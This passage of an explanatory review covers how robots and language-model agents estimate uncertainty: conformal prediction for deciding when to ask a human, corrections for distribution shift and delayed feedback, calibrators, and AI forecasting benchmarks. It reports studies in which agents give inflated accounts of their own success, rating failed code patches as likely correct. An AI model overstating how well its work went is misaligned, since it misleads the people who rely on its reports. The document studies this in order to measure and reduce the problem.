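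If the 18th smallest score is 0.75, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 25%. For the microwave instruction, the model might give the plastic bowl 50%, the metal bowl 35% and the other three options 5% each. The robot would keep both bowls, so it would ask for help.

The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means here that the 19 old cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. If no scores are tied, the score of the new case's right action is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 scores, so it has an 18/20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. It is among them exactly when it is no higher than the 18th smallest old score, which is also when the robot keeps the right action. The robot therefore keeps the right action with a probability of 90%, and ties can only raise this.

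The proof doesn't assume that the model's confidence values are good. Poor values only make the robot keep more options and ask for help more often. To rule out any options, though, the robot needs at least nine past cases for a 10% error target and 99 for a 1% target. With eight cases and a 10% target, the rule uses the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option.

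The 90% is an average over cases. If four in five instructions are clear and the robot always keeps the right action for those, it can lose the right action for half of the unclear ones and still meet the target. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. About 8% of sets of 19 would give a threshold that loses the right action more than 20% of the time. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues used 400 past cases and a stricter threshold, so that only 1% of such sets would give a threshold that misses the target. For a target error rate of 15%, this means choosing the threshold as if the target were about 11%.

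In a task with several steps, what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. Lin and colleagues warn that the later steps of an agent's run may therefore differ from the ones used for calibration. KnowNo handles this by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right action. If that step passes the threshold, so do all the others, and the guarantee covers the whole task.

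### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in a simulation where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table. The instructions were ambiguous about an object's name, the number of objects or their position. With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target than any alternative across the three kinds of ambiguity. Two alternatives prompted the model to say whether it was certain or which options were plausible, and neither let the user control the error rate.

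The researchers then tested KnowNo on real robots, comparing it mainly with a method they call Simple Set, which adds options from most to least confident until their combined confidence passes a chosen level. They set that level so that both methods planned equally well in simulation. One robot sorted three toy foods by a person's partly stated preferences, and another followed instructions in an office kitchen.

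| | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting (target 75%): KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Food sorting: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Food sorting: never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%): KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for the plan and needed less help than Simple Set. But it still needed a lot, and asking for help accounts for most of the improvement over never asking. In another test, where every instruction was ambiguous, the robot asked 92% of the time. These tests used Google's PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, and a better planner should need less help. The older GPT-3.5 favoured the last two options whatever they were. When Ren and colleagues used it instead of PaLM 2, plans still met the target, but the help rate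 in the kitchen rose from 67% to 86%.

The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because it couldn't always carry out a correct plan. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the action, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and the human always answers correctly.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how often the robot is right when it acts alone. In the kitchen it acted alone in 33% of trials, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from those trials, the robot was wrong in 39% of them. An agent that deletes storage volumes needs to know its error rate when it acts alone, because nobody checks those actions.

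Later systems apply the approach to other tasks. *CPNav* (2026) uses conformal sets to choose how a robot moves as it searches an unfamiliar building for an object. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), a robot checks the remaining candidates with a person until it finds the object the person meant. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planning model to leave fewer options, so the robot asks fewer questions.

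*From Debate to Decision* (2026) describes a system that pools the stated probabilities of several language models debating a question. The system answers if exactly one option remains and otherwise refers the question to a human. Across eight subjects, it would have referred 81.9% of the questions on which the models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Answers it gave before the last round of debate were right 90.0% to 96.8% of the time. However, the formal guarantee holds only for a round fixed in advance, so it does not apply if the system stops at the first round that leaves one option.

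### The first day in a new building

A robot that moves from an office kitchen to a hospital can no longer assume that its 400 past cases and the new one are exchangeable. The model may be confidently wrong about hospital equipment and give the right actions scores above the old threshold. The robot would then keep only one option, a wrong one, and act on it without asking.

A warning system can stay reliable when the mix of familiar failures changes, but become much less reliable when it meets a kind of failure missing from its data. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a system meant to miss at most 5% of a robot's failures. When the recorded data included failures from both halves of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5% even if the robot later started in one half much more often. When the data included no failures from one half,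 the miss rate rose sharply as the robot started in that half more often.

KnowNo's fifth option offers some protection against actions the model hasn't thought of. If the model's confidence in that option passes the threshold, the robot asks for help, and the human can supply the missing action. The option is a catch-all hypothesis, but its threshold was learned from experience in the old kitchen. In the hospital, a model that rarely needed the fifth option before may give it too little confidence.

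One response is to use a more cautious threshold that allows for a limited amount of change. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested this robust method alongside the ordinary one, and in nearly all cases both fell short of their 90% target. The actual change was far larger than the robust method can allow for at that target.

### Giving similar cases more weight

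Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of the guarantee survives. They give each past case *i* a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and use a weighted version of the threshold. Let *Z* be the sequence of all the cases, including the new one, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with the new case and case *i* swapped. The probability of keeping the right option is then at least

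$$1 - \alpha - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d(Z, Z^i)}{1 + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping two of them changes no probabilities, so every distance is 0 and the original guarantee holds.

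Deciding how much weight to give each past case is a form of the reference class problem. Suppose ten of the 19 cases come from an office with nothing in common with the hospital, nine come from the hospital, and all are independent. With equal weights, the bound subtracts 10/20, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 40%. If the robot gives the office cases no weight, the guarantee stays at 90%, but only nine cases remain. That is the fewest a 10% error target allows, and the threshold is then the highest of the nine scores. With only eight cases, the robot would have to keep every option.

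If a robot doesn't know when its surroundings changed, it can give older cases less weight. If each case has *ρ* times the weight of the next newer one and the last change was *k* cases ago, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. With *ρ* = 0.99, this limit takes 230 cases after a change to fall below 10 percentage points. A smaller *ρ* would shorten the wait, but at 0.9 or below the weights add up to less than nine full cases, so a robot with a 10% error target would always have to keep every option.

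In a simulation by Barber and colleagues with two abrupt changes, ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.5% of outcomes, against a target of 90%. Weights with *ρ* = 0.99 raised this to 88.4% but made the prediction intervals 14% wider on average. For the 2020 US presidential election, they used counties in the Eastern time zone to predict changes in the Democratic vote elsewhere. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 74.3% of the other counties.

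An agent usually can't calculate the bound, because it doesn't know the distances. It can choose weights by judgement, for example by giving recent cases more weight, but it can't be sure the loss of coverage will be small. Barber and colleagues say that if the new case is nothing like the data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

Another method sets the weights by comparing how common each kind of case is now with how common it was in the record. Suppose tangled deletions make up 5% of the record and 95% of the jobs at a new company, and the rest are simple. Tangled deletions are then 19 times as common as in the record and simple ones one-nineteenth as common, so each tangled one in the record should count 19 × 19, or 361, times as much as each simple one. This works if the right answer depends on the input in the same way in both places. As *Conformal Prediction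 Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) points out, it also requires knowing how common each kind of case is in both places, or having a sample from the new one. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) still needs new cases to learn the weights, but not their answers.

### Adjusting after every miss

An agent that finds out how each case turned out can correct its threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error target with a working level $\alpha_t$ that changes after every case:

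$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the set of kept options missed the right one and 0 if it didn't. With a target *α* of 10% and a step size *γ* of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. A lower level means a higher threshold, so the robot keeps more options. One miss cancels nine hits, and the level stays steady only if the robot misses one case in ten.

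Suppose the robot starts at a level of 0.10 in the hospital and misses the right action three times in a row. The level falls to 0.055, then 0.01, then −0.035. When the level is below zero, the robot keeps every option, including "an option not listed here", so it can't miss. It asks for help in each of the next seven cases, and the level rises back to zero.

This also explains the guarantee. The level never falls below −0.05, because misses stop once it is negative. After *T* cases it equals 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.1*T* − misses), so the number of misses is at most 0.1*T* + 3. In 100 cases the robot misses at most 13 times, whatever the hospital is like. Gibbs and Candès state a bound that covers both too many and too few misses, which with these numbers keeps the miss rate within 19/*T* of the target. Their bound is looser because a robot that starts out too cautious may take a long time to become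 less so.

Like the forecaster that stays calibrated against an adversary, this rule requires no assumption about how the cases arise, so its guarantee is weak. An agent could meet a 10% error target without looking at any case by keeping every option in nine cases out of ten and none in the tenth.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks with a step size of 0.005. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, a fixed threshold failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive threshold kept coverage close to 90%, averaged over two-year windows. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, reports that the adaptive rule restored coverage after a severe change but made the prediction sets much less informative.

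### When feedback comes late, rarely or never

The adaptive rule needs the result of one case before it sets the level for the next, but a deletion may look successful until somebody needs the data a month later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show that a fixed delay splits the rule into separate sequences that alternate. With a delay of five cases, the result of case 1 sets the level for case 6, that of case 2 sets it for case 7, and so on. Each of the five sequences can have three misses too many, so the hospital robot could have 15 instead of three. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) finds the same kind of growth. When answers arrive up to *D* rounds late, the constants in its guarantee are *D* times as large.

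El Halabi and Brandt argue that the harm from a delay in feedback depends mainly on how long old errors stay informative. A month's delay does little harm at a company that reorganises its storage every few years, but it makes the feedback nearly useless at one that reorganises every week. In their simulations, the ratio between the delay and the time errors stay informative explained performance well when each error resembled the one before it, and less well when the size of the errors varied or the process switched between states.

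A robot that asks for help only when it is unsure learns the right answer only in those cases, so it may never discover its confident mistakes. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent never finds out how its own predictions turned out. In each round, the paper's method randomly decides whether the agent predicts or asks for the right answer. Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have done in that round. Because the method picks the rounds for asking at random, they are a fair sample of all the cases, including those in which the agent would have been confident.

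Over *T* cases, the method is expected to ask for help in a fraction $T^{-1/3}$ of them, which is 10% of a thousand cases or 1% of a million. The guarantee applies to any sequence of cases fixed in advance, but it becomes useful only after many cases. With 11 candidate thresholds and a target of 90%, their bound guarantees coverage of about 49% over a thousand cases and 86% over a million, counting each question as a miss. They also prove that a cleverer rule for when to ask can't improve the worst case. Such a rule may still help in practice. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that asks its human teacher for more feedback when it detects that the teacher's behaviour has changed.

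An agent that gets no feedback can still monitor its own uncertainty. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the prediction sets according to how uncertain the model is about the new cases. In experiments on image classification and other large datasets, this nearly matched methods that use the correct answers. The improvement is not guaranteed, and it depends on the model becoming less confident where it makes more mistakes. If the model were confidently wrong about hospital equipment, its uncertainty would not reveal the errors.

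None of these corrections helps with a single irreversible action, since the adaptive rule becomes more cautious only after a miss. If an agent gives all its old cases zero weight before the first migration of a one-off system, the conformal threshold keeps every option and the agent has to ask a human. The guarantee then depends entirely on the human knowing the answer, and they may not if nobody has migrated the system before.

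## Agents that estimate their own chance of success

Developers who have no past cases for setting a conformal threshold can still ask an agent how likely it is to succeed, since a language model will give a number for even an unfamiliar task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared such estimates with results on 100 programming tasks.

The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted every task. A second agent running on the same model estimated the probability that the first would succeed. Before the attempt, this assessor could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.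 Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In another version of the review, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Average estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
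| Ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Review that looks for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Gemini solved 22% of the tasks but estimated, on average, a 77% chance that its finished patches were correct. If a company had accepted every patch with an estimate of at least 70%, the ordinary reviews would have let through 72% of the failed patches, and the reviews that looked for bugs would have let through 45%.

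The models' confidence fell during the attempts, but this did little to help identify failures. For GPT and Claude, average estimates for successful and failed attempts stayed within 5 percentage points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on the others (38 points), so stopping every run in which it lost confidence would have stopped good runs at least as often as bad ones. Gemini did better, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

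### Reviews that trust a plausible patch

The next table gives the AUROC of each estimate, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Review that looks for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

For all three models, the estimates made beforehand did better than the ordinary reviews, even though the reviewer saw the patch as well as the same task and code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The early assessor estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in the browser's engine. The reviewer saw sensible-looking code and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

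The evidence for a general pattern is weak. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude's 0.64 and 0.42 to 0.67 for its 0.55, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, the early estimates would do better for all three models about one time in eight, even if we treat the models as independent. Still, an early estimate is worth having before an irreversible command, because a review afterward comes too late.

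Looking for bugs improved calibration for all three models. In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier, and its one-line patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had given the patch an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that looked for bugs noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

A reviewer that looks for bugs could improve its calibration just by lowering its confidence in every patch. GPT seems to have done this, since its confidence fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 points on failed ones. A uniform drop helps when most patches fail, but if 80% of the patches had worked, lowering the average estimate from 73% to 61% would have made calibration worse. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that their reviewers found real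 faults. But these differences could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

For GPT, a simple correction curve fitted to the ordinary reviews lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while looking for bugs lowered it only to 0.30. But fitting the curve requires a record of similar tasks with known results, and the curve doesn't change the order of the estimates.

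None of these estimates had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the model's actual success rate, although nobody knew that rate in advance. The best scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, while the constant forecast would have scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20.

On average, GPT and Gemini both greatly overestimated the chance that each other's patches would succeed, as well as their own, so favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. Across 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's patches 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%.

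### Thirty-two attempts at the same task

Kaddour and colleagues observed one attempt by each model at each task, so they could check the estimates only on average. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, let each model try each task up to 32 times. The tasks involved typing commands into a terminal to do things such as configure a server or repair a program. Before trying a task, each model estimated its probability of success five times from the task description alone, without access to the files or the system, and the researchers averaged the five estimates.

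The study compared GLM-5.2, a large frontier model, with two small models of 9 billion parameters. Overconfidence is the average estimated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points.

| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks): success rate | 72.8% | 55.1% | 42.0% |
| TBLite: overconfidence | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks): success rate | 62.3% | 31.5% | 21.6% |
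| Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence | 15 | 24 | 41 |

The models gave lower estimates on the harder tasks, but not low enough. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, or 81%, and Qwen in none. Repeated attempts make it possible to tell that the estimate was about right for GLM and far too high for Qwen.

GLM's gap of 13 points is much smaller than the 35 to 77 points by which Kaddour and colleagues' models overestimated themselves before starting, partly because a model that succeeds more often has less room to overestimate itself. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can overestimate itself by at most 27 points, compared with 78 points for one that succeeds 22% of the time. GLM's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have got by always giving its overall success rate as its estimate.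 GLM was also the only frontier model in the study, so the results don't show how size affects self-knowledge in general.

### From 98% per step to 36% for the task

An agent that is 98% confident may mean that its next step is right or that the whole task will succeed. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then

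$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.364.$$

So an agent can be perfectly calibrated at every step and still fail almost two tasks in three. Small changes in the success rate per step make a large difference. At 99% per step, the agent completes the task 61% of the time, and at 97%, only 22%. It would need to be right 99.8% of the time at each step to have a 90% chance of finishing the task.

Multiplying step probabilities relies on the strong assumption that the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues showed, using two steps that depend on the same coin, that the product can be too low or too high when they aren't. If a task has 50 steps and each is right 98% of the time, the task's success rate can be anywhere from 0% to 98%. It is 98% if all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of runs, and 0% if every run contains exactly one mistake, with the mistakes spread evenly over the steps.

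The exact formula uses the probability that each step is right given that all the earlier ones were. If $Y_t$ is 1 when step *t* is right and 0 when it isn't, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(Y_t = 1 \mid Y_1 = \dots = Y_{t-1} = 1).$$

To estimate the later factors, developers need records of runs without any earlier mistakes, and these become scarce in long tasks.

Defining a right step is also hard. An agent may successfully delete a volume to free up space, but destroy data it needs for the next step. Lin and colleagues point out that we could instead count a step as right only if the task can still succeed afterwards. The task then succeeds exactly when every step is right. But an agent usually can't observe whether the task can still succeed, so judging a step becomes almost as hard as forecasting whether the whole task will succeed.

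Agents often correct their mistakes, but the formula still assumes that any mistake makes the task fail. If the agent in the example corrects three quarters of its errors, only 0.5% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of finishing the task rises from 36% to 78%.

The calculation also fails when an agent gathers information. Oh and colleagues express the uncertainty of a run as a sum, with one term for the original request and further terms for each action and reply. If each term is the negative logarithm of a probability, adding the terms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so every extra step makes the run look less certain. But an agent may take an extra step to become more certain. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a booking agent must decide whether to complete a reservation or first ask about dates and budget.

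Suppose the agent considers Friday and Saturday equally likely, and books correctly 98% of the time if it has the right day. If it books immediately, it succeeds 49% of the time. If it asks first and gets a clear answer 98% of the time, it succeeds at least 96% of the time (0.98 × 0.98). Asking adds a step that can go wrong, but it almost doubles the chance of success. Oh and colleagues conclude that simply combining the uncertainty of separate steps may be unsuitable for agents that can learn as they go.

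Developers can avoid the multiplication by asking the agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues did this at checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a forecast based only on the step number. Averaging over all the checkpoints also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs.

### Calibrators fitted to whole runs

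Another approach is to look for signs of trouble in the complete run, without using the agent's own estimate of its success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) computes 48 measurements of a run from the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or word fragment it wrote. These include how much the model's certainty varied within a step, how it changed between steps, and how high it was at the beginning and end of the run. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the measurements into a probability of success.

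The calibrator is a simple model that can learn from a few hundred runs with known results. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the agents' stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.45 and an AUROC of 0.59. A version of the calibrator that drops the less useful measurements had a calibration error of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.71.

Zhang and colleagues also applied calibrators to datasets they had not trained on. The numbers in brackets are for a calibrator trained on the target dataset.

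| Trained on | Used on | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | HotpotQA (linked factual questions) | 0.07 (0.08) | 0.73 (0.73) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA (difficult science) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.71) |
| MMLU-Pro (academic multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 0.03 (0.06) | 0.69 (0.67) |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.08 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.82) |
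| MMLU-Pro | HLE (very hard expert questions) | 0.50 (0.03) | 0.65 (0.64) |

The calibrators transferred well to similar questions and sometimes to quite different ones. In the last row, the calibrator's probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average, but it ranked the answers as well as a calibrator trained on those questions. It had presumably learned how often agents succeed on MMLU-Pro, which is much easier. The same signs of trouble still helped it rank answers, but agents that showed them succeeded at a different rate on the new questions.

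Zhang and colleagues trained a general calibrator on seven combined datasets and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its calibration error was 0.12, lower than the 0.14 of a calibrator trained on GAIA itself. However, its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.69 for the calibrator trained on GAIA. So the general calibrator got the average level about right on unfamiliar tasks but separated successes from failures less well than the GAIA-trained one.

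Developers can't use this method with every model, because many companies don't reveal their models' word probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested it on completed runs, but they suggest that the same measurements could work on unfinished ones, as an agent would need before taking an irreversible step.

### Training on how the task ended

Developers can also train an agent to state better probabilities. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, state at every step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. A proper scoring rule compared each probability with the final result. The method doesn't require judging whether each step was right, because every step in a successful attempt counts as a success.

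In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, training lowered the expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward used. The agent still completed about 20% of its tasks. Much of the improvement came from learning that it usually fails. Failed attempts lasted longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful attempts. An agent that always estimated its chance of success at 5.7% would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

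The first three steps are a better test, because the agent can't yet tell that an attempt has gone on too long. An agent that always stated the average success rate would score 0.161 on these steps (lower is better). The untrained agent scored 0.229 and the trained ones between 0.137 and 0.157, so the trained agents had learned a little more than the average. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 49% of the time before training and 56% to 66% afterwards.

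Hathidara then separated recognising an easy task from recognising a good attempt, two skills that AUROC usually combines. The trained agents could tell earlier which tasks they were likely to solve. But when the same task had both successful and failed attempts, early confidence distinguished them about as poorly as it had before training (AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.61). An agent that relies on such confidence may recognise a risky kind of task but miss a mistake it has just made.

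In a second environment, the text-adventure simulator TextWorld, training did help the agent recognise good attempts, but only near the start. Hathidara trained a separate agent for TextWorld, so both results cover new tasks in a familiar environment. They don't show whether an agent trained on household tasks would give sensible probabilities in a company's cloud account.

### An ambiguous request or a difficult action

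Even with an accurate probability of failure, an agent needs to know why it might fail before it can decide what to do. Suppose an agent has only a 60% chance of buying the right shirt. If the shop sells dozens of similar shirts, the agent should search more carefully. If the customer never gave a size, searching won't help and the agent should ask for one.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give two numbers at each step. *Action confidence* is how sure the agent is that its action will help, given its understanding of the task. *Request uncertainty* runs from 0, for a fully specified request, to 1, when critical details are missing. If request uncertainty reaches a chosen threshold, the agent asks the user instead of acting. The method changes only the prompt, so it works with models whose internals are inaccessible.

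Matsnev tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which left out something important. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked. An agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67. On the household tasks, the new prompt's average F1 was 73% higher, in relative terms, than that of a prompt that asked for a single confidence estimate, and 36% higher than that of a method that also kept past confidence estimates in the agent's memory. The new prompt did best with all five models on the shopping tasks and with four of the five on the household tasks.

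Separating the two numbers is most useful when the user has the missing information. If a company has described its first migration clearly, request uncertainty should be near zero, but the migration may still fail for reasons that neither the company nor the agent has thought of.

### Ranking tasks without trusting the numbers

A company can use badly calibrated confidence scores if it only needs to know which tasks are riskier. For example, if its engineers have time to check 20 of 100 patches, they can check the 20 with the lowest scores. Kaddour and colleagues found that, for both GPT and Claude, the method that ranked tasks best was also the most overconfident. This method took the higher of the estimates made before and after the task. Its AUROCs were 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, and it was overconfident by 44 and 46 percentage points, respectively.

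*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared possible ranking signals for five models on 478 tool-use tasks, many of them in simulated customer service. The probabilities of the words in an agent's actions are almost free to use where a company reveals them, but they were unreliable. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone support tasks, averaging one such score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Of 240 combinations of score, model and dataset, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5.

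Asking the model to judge its own transcript was more dependable and needed only one extra call. When the five models were asked whether they had succeeded on one general set of tool-use tasks, the probability they gave to "True" had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85. But on airline bookings, the AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.66.

The similarity of an agent's behavior across repeated runs of a task was often what best predicted success. One method compares which tools the agent used in each run, and another asks a separate model whether two runs reached the same outcome. The second method had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on airline bookings, but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on telephone support, where 11% of attempts succeeded and the separate model was mostly comparing one failure with another. An agent that misunderstands a system in the same way every time will also look reliable.

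Agreement between models can mislead too. Before the programming tasks, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested agreed in 87% of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewers looked for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct.

When an agent can safely make many attempts, even a crude ranking of them can be useful. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose the best of 32 completed attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each TBLite task. Random choices succeeded 42% of the time, Qwen's own choices 54%, and GLM-5.2's 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%.

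For ordinary tasks, self-assessment seems the sensible place to start, with repeated runs where practical and some past results to check that the agent's estimates rank tasks correctly. An agent deciding whether to delete a storage volume has fewer options. A ranking can suggest that this deletion is riskier than the last one, but the agent needs to know whether the risk is above 5%, and converting a rank into a probability requires past results from similar cases. The agent also can't repeat the deletion of a live volume to see whether the runs agree. Bouchard and Chauhan tested a safer substitute on airline bookings. They kept the conversation fixed and had GPT-4o-mini choose only its next action again, and the best AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

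## AI forecasters on questions with and without precedents

Forecasting tournaments give AI systems a track record, which an agent with a new task lacks. The systems assign probabilities to the possible answers to hundreds of questions about politics, business and science, and these forecasts are scored once the outcomes are known. During 2026 the best systems became roughly as accurate as expert human forecasters. But most tournament questions resemble earlier ones, and there is much less evidence about how well AI systems forecast the ones that don't.

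### From a question to a probability

Most AI forecasters are ordinary language models with a *scaffold*, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as a program that leads the model through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start subagents. The details vary, but a typical system works like this:

1. It writes sub-questions and search queries, gathers documents and discards any that are old or irrelevant.
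2. It looks for a base rate (how often similar things have happened) and adjusts it for the case at hand.
3. It makes several forecasts, often with different models, and combines them.
4. It corrects the result for past overconfidence or underconfidence and keeps it away from 0% and 100%.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs simple bots of its own and has published their prompt for yes-or-no questions. The model has to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

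How a system combines its draft forecasts can matter a lot for unusual events. Suppose five drafts give an event probabilities of 2%, 4%, 5%, 9% and 30%. The mean is 10% and the median is 5%. Taking the median limits the effect of one mistaken draft, but it also discards the warning if only the 30% draft accounted for something new.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots combine forecasts, recalibrate them and cap the extremes. A common way to recalibrate a probability *p* is

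$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where developers fit *a* and *b* to past forecasts with known outcomes. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.8, a forecast of 5% becomes 8.7%. This helps only if the bot is overconfident on the new question in the same way as on the old ones. A cap at 1% and 99% limits the logarithmic penalty to 4.6, but the forecaster can then no longer distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a million.

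Bots seem to gain most from research. Winning bots used about 1.7 distinct research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes the company's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and Vatican newsletters for another. The writer argues that people often substitute judgement for analysis they have no time to do, while an AI can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. This gives the AI a large advantage on questions for which base rates exist.

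### Level with superforecasters?

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that contains only questions whose answers nobody yet knows, so models can't have read them in training. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting platforms, and each comes with the platform's price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

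In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance 41% of the time. High p-values don't prove equal accuracy, because too little data can also produce them. Cassi's system was also the first AI system the institute named as ranking above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers these questions a better test because they often require judgement about novel, one-off events.

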